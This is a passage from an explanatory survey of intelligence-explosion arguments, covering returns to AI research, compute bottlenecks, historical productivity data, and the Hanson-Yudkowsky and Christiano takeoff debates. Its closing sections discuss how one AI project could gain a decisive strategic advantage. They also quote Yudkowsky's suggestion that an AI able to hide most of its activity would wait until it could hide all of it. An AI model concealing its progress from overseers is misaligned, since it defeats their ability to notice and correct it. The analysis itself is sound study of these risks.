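Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of these to advanced AI. Epoch's 90% range for it runs from 0.8, where progress slows, to 2.4, where each doubling takes two-thirds as long as the last. The range understates the uncertainty, because a count of researchers doesn't measure changes in their average ability.

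Eth and Davidson then make two adjustments. The vision data cover only training efficiency, not techniques that developers apply after training or entirely new capabilities. Each of these might double r, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. But researchers made these discoveries while computing power was growing rapidly, and might have made far fewer without that growth. For a world with fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson therefore reduce their guess to between 0.5 and 2. They conclude that an explosion driven by software alone is fairly likely, but the threshold lies inside their range, and the adjustments that produced the range are judgements rather than measurements. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill are more cautious in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They found the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak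 and the models leave out important features of AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate a lower r for language models. They count computing power for experiments as part of research effort, alongside staff, and estimate that effort and algorithmic efficiency both tripled each year. That puts r at 1, the threshold. However, the estimates they list for efficiency growth in large models range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. If effort tripled each year, those estimates would put r between 0.8 and 2.1.

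Even researchers who expect a software explosion think it would probably be limited. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden give about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

### Shortages of chips and people

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If the supply of chips is fixed, millions of additional AI researchers might have to wait for one another's experiments to finish.

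How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is high, researchers can make up for scarce chips by thinking harder about fewer experiments. When it is near zero, research needs labour and chips in fixed proportions, as a bus company needs drivers and buses. In the r = 2 example with fixed chips, a σ of zero would hold research effort constant, and each doubling would take 1.41 times as long as the last instead of 0.71 times.

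In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative price of labour and computing. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field. In their baseline model, labour and computing are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. Their second model accounts for experiments near the frontier needing more computing as the best models grow, and in that model σ is about zero. They warn that their data on computing and wages are limited.

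The two models differ on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. Suppose better software halves the computing needed to train a system of a given ability. If researchers can keep learning from systems of that ability, they can run twice as many experiments, and research effort rises with A as in the worked example. If they have to test their ideas on ever larger systems, the larger systems use up the savings.

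Eth and Davidson think researchers could learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, and concentrate on methods such as better prompting, which need little computing.

Cunningham and colleagues cite some evidence against this from Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. If new algorithms help only at larger scales, automated research on fixed hardware would stall. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which an AI's capability equals the computing power used to train it, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the level of its algorithms, A. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until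 there are more chips. But they also offer another explanation for Gundlach's finding. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large scales because their companies were buying more chips, and might have found different ones if chips had been scarce.

A shortage of people could slow the loop in a similar way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. As the technology improves, AI becomes more efficient at its own tasks and the share that only humans can do shrinks. In the extreme case where no task can substitute for another, the human tasks limit the pace of research once AI has plenty of capacity for its own. Research then speeds up only as people concentrate on fewer tasks, and output doubles each time the human share halves. If software quality, A, had to quadruple for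 the share to halve, research effort would rise with the square root of A, and r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

Thorstad's bottleneck argument corresponds to the case where the human share of the work never shrinks, which puts a fixed limit on the speed-up. His opponents expect AI to take over the remaining tasks as it improves. Both possibilities are consistent with the model, and the outcome depends on how quickly the human share falls.

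### The time each round takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers improve AI in rounds. They think of a change, test it, train a new model and use that model to work on the next change. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He shows that, however large the improvements are, AI ability cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

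The proof is that if no round can take less than a month, at most 12 rounds fit into a year, and 12 finite improvements add up to a finite improvement. A finite-time singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite period, as well as gains that add up without limit. Rounds that halve in length each time, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, would fit into a finite period, but rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would not, because their total length grows without limit. Yampolskiy's reply to Walsh uses the same series, but here it counts against a singularity.

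If improvements in the r = 2 example reach the AI researchers only every three months, the software is 6.7 times better after a year than at the start, compared with 68 times in the continuous version. Its quality no longer becomes infinite in month 14, but by the end of the second year the software is about 870 times better than at the start, and its growth is still accelerating.

Ord thinks generation times probably cannot fall below some minimum. A new generation of chip-making machines takes decades to design, and better pretraining, the long first phase of training a model, takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it within seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Eth and Davidson had suggested that better algorithms could shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could make its models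 ten times larger and still train them in a third of the time. Ord accepts that this could continue for a while, but doubts it could bring generation times close to zero.

In the path he finds plausible, progress first grows exponentially at the pace of human research, then accelerates as AI shortens the rounds. When the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and it finally levels off. His argument is strong against a finite-time singularity but much weaker against an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense. As he points out, research at a constant ten times its former speed would deliver a decade of progress every year.

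Ord also doubts that early data could show which growth path AI is on. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be faster than exponential, but a quantity that kept growing in this pattern would not reach infinity in finite time. Near the threshold, small differences in returns produce completely different outcomes, and existing measures of AI ability are too noisy to detect those differences.

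### How strong the loop is now

The worked example starts after AI has taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the loop is while people still do much of the work. They ask whether it is strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would speed up even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. In their model this happens if

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

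They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. On past trends, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. With r at 1, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points for the loop to sustain itself, so each point must increase research effort by about 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. If they are right, productivity rose by about 9% per point, roughly 60% of what the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that research output rises by less than engineers' productivity because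 engineers' work is only part of research.

This is the most direct quantitative evidence in the models that AI is not yet in a runaway loop, but it depends heavily on the estimate of r. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% per point and the 9% estimate exceeds it. With the estimate that efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18%.

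The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI's contribution was growing. Cunningham and colleagues expect each additional point to add more to research than the last, and say that a self-sustaining acceleration is possible in the near future. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's authors, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call their calibration "very loose" in a July note published by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. They do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

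A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress as long as companies keep hiring and buying chips. By the same equations, a loop at 60% of the required strength would eventually multiply the growth from those inputs by about two and a half. An acceleration inside an AI company, such as the one at Anthropic that METR later attributed mostly to AI, therefore doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself.

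An acceleration could also be brief or narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think temporary "growth spurts" are likely, because AI will be better at some parts of the work than others, and the parts it does less well will become the bottleneck. They also think AI might improve rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without gaining the judgement that most other work requires. Progress in algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate without much effect on the wider economy.

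The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) put more weight on rising costs. They show that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. Rising costs alone don't rule one out, though, because costs also rise in the r = 2 column of the worked example.

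### Feedback through the whole economy

The software models hold the number of chips fixed, which makes runaway growth harder. In a wider loop, AI raises output, and some of that output pays for more chips, factories and AI workers. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise economic growth on its own, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

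In a 2023 review of the arguments about explosive growth, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu use this wider loop to answer the objection from diminishing returns. They argue that growth can still accelerate if the returns to producing ideas diminish slowly enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* contrasts their reply with economy-wide evidence that research productivity is falling sharply.

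A simple case shows why growth can keep accelerating even when the returns to research are quite low. Suppose machines and AI do all the work, so doubling their number doubles output even without new technology, and each doubling also supports enough research to raise productivity by 10%. Output then rises 2.2-fold each time the number of machines doubles, and the next doubling takes 9% less time. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into 11 times the length of the first. The same returns, equivalent to an r of about 0.14, would stop the software loop almost at once, because each doubling would take about 77 times as long as the last.

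The argument is sound if machines can reproduce everything that production requires. If land, energy or minerals were scarce, doubling the machines might raise output by only 80%. A 10% gain in productivity would then bring the increase to 98%, just short of doubling, and growth would slow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, combines both kinds of feedback. Advances in one research field help the others, and higher output pays for more research. Together, these effects can allow automated research to overcome diminishing returns even if neither is strong enough alone.

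The economic loop is slower than the software loop, because companies have to build data centres and power stations, which other people can block. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Erdil and Besiroglu's reply therefore supports the prediction that growth will accelerate over years or decades more strongly than it supports a takeoff within months. In the example above, if the first doubling of the economy took five years, the second would still take four and a half.

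## Historical data on research, technology and economic growth

Historical data can help economists estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find. They have data on some kinds of research going back to the 1930s, and much rougher estimates of the size of the economy over two million years. The shorter series are mostly evidence against runaway progress, while the longest, which is also the least reliable, is evidence for it.

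### Research productivity

Thorstad's claim that good ideas become harder to find draws on work by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided the progress in a field by the research effort behind it:

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

The growth rate is a percentage change, such as the yearly rise in crop yields. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired. If a fixed number of researchers could keep a field growing at a fixed rate, research productivity would stay constant.

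Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell in almost every area they studied. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, but by 2014 chip makers needed 18 times as much research effort as in 1971 to keep up that pace. In the 2017 working-paper version of the study, estimates of this increase range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on whose spending is counted as part of the industry.

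The table gives some of their results. The crop figures count only research on seeds, and the heart disease figures measure effort by published clinical trials. The last column converts their estimates of diminishing returns into r, assuming that researchers do not duplicate one another's work.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
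| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 0.3 |
| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 5 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 0.14 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 0.15 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 0.4 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | – |

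There are exceptions. Research productivity for cotton rose if research on pesticides and herbicides is included. In cancer research, the years of life saved per clinical trial rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006. Ideas in a field can apparently get easier to find for a while before they get harder.

The last column complicates the sceptics' use of this evidence. Moore's law is their favourite example of rising difficulty, yet its r is 5, far above the threshold of 1 for runaway growth. Each doubling of chip density took only about 15% more research effort than the one before. If every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have kept accelerating. In the economy as a whole, each doubling of productivity takes about ten times the effort of the last, so progress would quickly slow even with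 the same feedback. AI software might resemble either case, and direct estimates of its r fall on both sides of the threshold.

Some economists also dispute measuring research progress by percentage growth. A short reply in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* describes it as odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. Raising transistor density from 32 million to 64 million times its original level is a much bigger step than the first doubling, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people. Measured in transistors added per chip, each researcher in 2014 achieved more than 100,000 times as much as one in 1971.

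Thomas Philippon has developed this objection into a theory. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) finds that total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises linearly. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find the same across countries and periods, even with a statistical method that starts out strongly favouring exponential growth. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by two points a year, growth is 2% at first and 1% after 50 years, although nothing has gone wrong with research. On this view, falling percentages are less alarming than they look, but linear growth is even further from an explosion than exponential growth. Philippon's model does allow the yearly increase to change from one era to another.

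### Kurzweil's chart of milestones

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration goes back much further. In *The Singularity Is Near* he plotted major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples, and the points lie close to a straight line.

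The physicist Theodore Modis had compiled a similar list, which Kurzweil also used. The dates below are from Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) and count back from the year 2000.

| Milestone | Years ago | Years until the next | Gap as a share of the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Democracy, city states | 2,437 | 997 | 41% |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 63% |
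| Printing press, scientific method | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Steam engine, political revolutions | 223 | 123 | 55% |
| Modern physics, radio, cars | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | – | – |

If each gap is about half of the time left before 2000, infinitely many milestones fit in before 2000. The pattern therefore describes a finite-time singularity, but its date is the year from which the person drawing the chart counts back. The writer Kevin Kelly pointed this out in 2006, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He wrote that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. Modis's dates support this. Counted back from 1777, the first three gaps in the table are 53%, 45% and 74% of the time left, which would look much the same on a logarithmic chart.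 The blogger Kevin Drum had already extended Kurzweil's line to 2005 and found that the Singularity should be imminent rather than 40 years away.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called the extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a straight line can be extended only if the time axis is linear, as in his charts of computing power per dollar, and new technologies are available to continue the trend. He said that the milestone charts show only acceleration. This fairly defends his date of 2045, which he did not take from the milestones, but it also means that the milestones are not evidence for any particular date.

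The milestones on the chart may not be good evidence of acceleration either. The biologist PZ Myers objected that many of the early ones are arbitrary. Mammals, primates and humans appear because they are steps in human evolution. A similar list of steps in the evolution of cows would also seem to show acceleration, at least until humans invented tools.

Kurzweil answers the charge of selection with a chart that combines 15 lists of milestones from different sources, including Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar. These milestones also fall roughly along a straight line. But Modis, who collected the lists, has since said that only 12 of them were independent. He had added the dates to one list himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and he had the other lists in front of him when he did this. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

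Independent lists can also share a bias, because people remember recent events better than distant ones. Modis mentions an acquaintance who told him Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. Modis doubted that anyone would remember Facebook in a thousand years. If historians name as many events from the past century as from the nine centuries before it, the gaps between events will shrink in the way the chart shows, even if nothing has accelerated.

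### S-curves mistaken for exponentials

Modis also argues that natural growth never stays exponential and always follows an S-curve. By his calculation, an S-curve is hard to tell apart from an exponential until it reaches about 13% of its ceiling. He assumes that a trend cannot seriously affect society until it has reached roughly a tenth of its ceiling. It follows that any trend already transforming society can grow only another seven- to fourteenfold, which is too little for a singularity.

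The assumption carries most of the argument, and Modis supports it with only a few examples. His forecasts are a better test of the method, and several have failed:

- He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. Intel's Poulson chip of 2012 had 3.1 billion, and Apple's M3 Max of 2023 had 92 billion, about 30 times as many.
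- He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of people, at least for a decade or so. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world's population was online.
- He expected American economic growth to slow progressively from 2013. Over the following decade it was slightly faster than in the decade before.

Modis's method works better for world population, which has followed an S-curve since 1900 with a ceiling of under 10 billion. But when he fits the same kind of curve to population since the time of Christ, he gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion in the year 2700. The early part of an S-curve contains very little information about where it will end. Kurzweil holds that new technologies replace those that level off. Modis argues in response that a series of small S-curves forms a large one, which also has a ceiling. That may be true, but nobody can tell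 how high that ceiling is.

Modis also fitted both kinds of curve to his milestones. On the accelerating curve, the next milestones were due in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and by 2022 there would be a new one every six days. On the S-curve, the next two were due in 2033 and 2078. In a 2021 article, he reported that he had seen no new milestone in 20 years. The accelerating curve has failed as a forecast. The S-curve is harder to judge because the result depends on whether the AI systems of the 2020s count as a milestone on the scale of the transistor. If they do, that milestone came a decade early.

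### Patents as a measure of invention

In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner claimed that innovation had been declining for more than a century. He took about 7,200 innovations from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. This rate peaked in 1873, and American patents per head of the US population peaked in 1915.

Dividing by population makes this a measure of how inventive the average person is, not of how fast technology advances. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so total innovations could have risen while innovations per person fell. The first series may also undercount recent inventions, the reverse of Kurzweil's problem, because historians may not yet have recognized which ones matter.

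The fall in US patents per head has since reversed. The US patent office granted about 43,000 patents in 1915 and more than 350,000 in 2019, an eightfold rise, while the population little more than tripled. About half of the recent patents went to foreign inventors, but even without them the rate per head is above its 1915 level. This does not prove that innovation has recovered, because patents vary greatly in value and their number depends on the law, how strict examiners are, and whether companies want large collections of patents to use against competitors. Bloom and colleagues' approach is better in this respect because it measures results such as crop yields.

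### Slowing growth and Nordhaus's tests

Economic statistics avoid the problem of choosing milestones. The economist Robert Gordon points out that American growth slowed around 1970 and again after the financial crisis of 2008, and he sees no sign of a coming Singularity in the data. By his estimates, total factor productivity has grown about a third as fast since 1970 as it did between 1920 and 1970. Computers brought a revival between 1996 and 2004, but Gordon considers it temporary.

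US productivity growth has picked up recently, but only to about its long-run average. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour of work grew by roughly 2% a year from the end of 2019 through 2025, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.1% since 1947.

The Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus worked out what national statistics should look like if a singularity were approaching. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021) defines a singularity as a sharp and continuing rise in economic growth caused by information technology. Whether one occurs depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs. The economist Robin Hanson describes a typical simulation in *Failed Singularity Model*. The number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity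 of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, businesses rely more heavily on machines as the machines improve. Capital slowly comes to dominate the economy, and growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays the same.

This model makes six predictions:

- Productivity growth should accelerate. It has slowed.
- The share of national income that goes to the owners of capital should rise towards 100%. It has risen, but slowly.
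- The price of capital goods should fall faster and faster. It has not.
- The stock of capital should grow relative to output. It has shrunk.
- Computers, software and similar goods should make up more and more of the capital stock. They have, but again slowly.
- Wage growth should accelerate. It has slowed.

Two of the six tests pass, and the other four fail with the opposite sign to the one the model predicts. According to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*, Nordhaus concludes that a singularity is not near, meaning not before 2100.

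These results are strong evidence that a singularity was not already building up gradually through the whole economy when Nordhaus collected his data. They are much weaker evidence against an explosion that begins in AI research. Nordhaus set out his approach in a draft as early as January 2017 and finished the tests before businesses made much use of generative AI. Even now, a rapid improvement in software inside a few companies would not appear in national wages or capital stocks until other businesses had bought the software and reorganized their work around it. The decades-long acceleration in Nordhaus's simulation would have time to show up in these statistics, but a takeoff lasting months would not.

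### Two million years of growth

Over a longer period, economic growth has accelerated greatly. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. Starting from the year 0, the doublings took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The next doubling took 20 years and the one after that took longer, although someone looking at this series in 1975 could reasonably have expected the next doubling to be shorter still.

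Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, interprets economic history as a few long periods, or modes, of steady exponential growth with rapid transitions between them. The world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years with modern industry. If another transition of similar size occurred, the economy would double every week or two. In the December 2000 version, Hanson says that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. Growth within that mode would still be exponential, so this prediction differs from a finite-time singularity. Hanson also fitted a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. The best fit reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, compared with less than 2% for his own model.

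Two transitions are a small sample from which to predict a third. In the version of the model Hanson preferred, the industrial mode had a true doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world was still approaching. That implied growth of more than 5% a year by 2020, but actual growth has been about 3%.

The early data are also very weak. Hanson's series has 54 points, and only two predate 10,000 BC. Nobody recorded output for most of history, so DeLong calculated it from estimates of population. In the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had published a statistical model of the series admitted that "the data are so bad" that sophisticated mathematics may offer little more insight than verbal argument.

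In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the acceleration. More people have more ideas, and one person's idea can benefit everyone. Before modern times, better technology mostly led to more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. In the simplest version, the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Kremer tested this on regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the largest region (Europe, Asia and Africa together) had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and finally Tasmania. This is what his theory predicts, although five or so regions are too few to rule out other explanations.

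Kremer's loop then stopped working because people had fewer children as they became richer. World population growth fell from over 2% a year in the 1960s to less than 1% today. New ideas kept raising incomes, but they no longer led to a larger population that could produce more ideas.

### Researchers who can be copied

AI might restore the feedback loop, because higher output could pay for more AI researchers, much as more food once supported more people. Copying an AI researcher also avoids the roughly 25 years it takes to raise and educate a human one.

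This changes what the 20th-century record implies about the Singularity. Bloom and colleagues found that ideas got harder to find, while research effort grew slowly enough that progress stayed steady or declined. Ideas might well keep getting harder to find when AIs do the research. But the growth in effort, which across the US economy was 4.3% a year, or a doubling every 16 years, depended on how many people were available and how much governments and companies chose to spend.

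At the economy-wide r of about 0.3, effort growing at that rate raises productivity by about 1.3% a year. If effort doubled every year, productivity would grow by about 20% a year, even though an r of 0.3 is far too low for a software explosion. That growth would last only as long as the number of AI researchers kept doubling, so the supply of chips and power stations would eventually limit it.

The historical record cannot show whether research would keep up, because the number of researchers has never grown at anything like this rate. Research in some of the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied would probably fall behind. Corn takes a season to grow, and heart drug trials have to follow patients for years, however many researchers there are.

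## Why competition is said to prevent a single winner

AI systems that do research and can be copied might speed up research enormously without giving any one party control of the results. Britain led the Industrial Revolution, but other countries soon had steam engines and railways, and many critics of the Singularity expect AI to spread in the same way. This argument holds even without diminishing returns, as long as the leader stays close to its rivals.

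### The argument in steps

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had often heard this argument, and Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, summarizes it before attacking it. In full, it has five steps:

1. Several developers work near the frontier, so the leader is only slightly ahead. This is an empirical claim, which researchers can test by comparing AI models.
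2. The leader's improvements soon reach its rivals, because people leak them, copy them or sell them. This is also empirical.
3. A project that trades with the world economy improves faster than one that works alone, so a leader that keeps everything to itself falls behind. This is partly empirical. Trade has made countries and companies richer, but no company has yet had a product that could take over all its research.
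4. If a project gets ahead anyway and tries to seize power, its rivals join forces to stop it. This is a prediction about how people, and perhaps AIs, would behave, and the evidence for it comes from historical analogies.
5. Therefore no single system breaks away from the rest.

The conclusion is about a takeoff, but all the evidence comes from a period in which people have done most of the research. Even if followers are close behind today, the argument still needs a reason to think they would keep up if progress became much faster.

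### A small team against the world economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they debated the same themes live in June 2011, and Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the exchange as an e-book in 2013.

Yudkowsky predicted "foom", which he defined as a "fast, local increase in capability" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). By "fast" he meant weeks or hours. An AI would become far smarter than anything else around and soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop. Hanson expected something more like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's view that many people would improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and that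 each technology would help people invent others, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

Hanson accepted that machines would eventually outperform people at nearly every mental task, and that economic growth might become much faster as a result, but he disputed that this change would be "local". *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he rejects, in which a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds one big innovation in software architecture and applies it to its own AI.

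Hanson explained his objection most fully in a 2014 post about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He argued that intelligence is just the ability to do many mental tasks, and that it depends on thousands of separate modules, so there is no single place to improve it. A small project would have to improve thousands of modules faster than the rest of the world, which is also trying hard to innovate. Software that makes it easier to write better software would help outsiders nearly as much as the project itself. If the project kept its software secret to prevent this, it would lose the income it needed to grow. Hanson compared believers in foom to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that an industry based on iron and coal is coming, and who might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry and threatening the town with it.

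Yudkowsky doubted that AIs with different designs could make much use of one another's improvements. He also questioned whether a sufficiently advanced project would need to trade. In "Total Nano Domination", a post in his e-book with Hanson, he considered a group whose machines could make almost anything from raw materials, including more such machines. Hanson responded with "Dreams of Autarky", an older essay in which he argued that people habitually overestimate how self-sufficient future colonies, factories and machines will be.

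Deep learning has since undermined Hanson's picture of intelligence as thousands of separately built modules. One neural-network design, the transformer, works for language, images, computer code and much else, and AI has advanced far faster than Hanson expected in 2014, when he thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries". The transformer was the kind of broad insight that Yudkowsky expected, but it did not stay within one company, because Google researchers published it in 2017 and their competitors built products on it.

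### Christiano's slow takeoff and the sudden insight

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, made the case for gradual progress more precise in "Takeoff speeds" (2018). According to AI Impacts, he counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, while at 3% growth the world economy takes 23 years to double. Christiano's slow takeoff is slow only compared with foom. Bostrom uses "slow" only for takeoffs that last decades or centuries.

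Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the economy and give its owners almost as much military power as the better one would. The incredibly intelligent AI would therefore arrive in a world full of systems nearly as strong.

An obvious objection is that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, so a small change could greatly increase usefulness at once. AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so he expects it to rise more evenly in AI.

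Yudkowsky replies in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), which contains his comments on the post and a conversation between the two. He accepts that every breakthrough has precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology has anything like 95% of the effect. He asks which cryptocurrency had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions a year earlier. He also argues that an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to wait until it could hide everything. Another of his examples is the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which had been almost able to do so an hour earlier.

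In a nuclear reactor, a tiny improvement can matter. If every 100 atoms that split cause 99 more to split, the reaction dies out, but if they cause 101, the number of atoms splitting grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 generations. Automated AI research has a similar threshold where the returns to research, r, equal 1, and one project might cross it before the others. But each generation in a reactor lasts a fraction of a second, so even 1% growth per generation is extremely fast. An AI project that needed months to train each new model would pull ahead of the others slowly if it were only just over the threshold.

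Yudkowsky's examples show that Christiano's conclusion doesn't follow automatically, because a near-miss can have almost no effect even when the next version can have an enormous one. But a single winner would also have to gain a large advantage before others learned how to copy it, and Bitcoin soon had hundreds of imitators.

### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose a follower has a lag of four months, so that whatever the leader can do today, the follower will be able to do four months from now. How far ahead the leader is depends on how quickly capability doubles:

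leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

The table gives the leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's.

| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month | Every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 | about 400 |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 2 weeks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |

A four-month lag can therefore leave followers close to the leader or hopelessly behind. If capabilities add up, two followers together can match a leader twice as capable as each of them, but matching a leader four months ahead takes about 400 followers when capability doubles every two weeks.

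The gap would widen over weeks and months. If the leader started out twice as capable as the follower and suddenly began to double its capability every two weeks, while the follower still doubled every four months, the leader would be about 8 times as capable after one month, 29 times after two and 400 times after four. Rivals who wanted to stop the leader would have to notice and act within weeks, and the leader could make that harder by hiding its progress.

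Copying could keep followers close to the leader even as progress speeds up. If the doubling time and the followers' lag both fell from four months to two weeks, the leader would still be only twice as capable as each follower. If the lag stayed at four months while the doubling time fell, the leader's advantage would grow. The competition argument therefore depends on the lag shrinking about as fast as the doubling time.

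Even an AI that was 400 times as good as its rivals at writing software might not have a decisive advantage. It would not have 400 times as many factories or soldiers, and it would need time to turn better software into power over the physical world.

Bostrom also compares the lag between AI projects with the speed of takeoff when he argues that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He expects the lag to resemble that between countries that developed nuclear weapons or rockets, which was often several years. If takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the first project is likely to finish its takeoff before the second begins.

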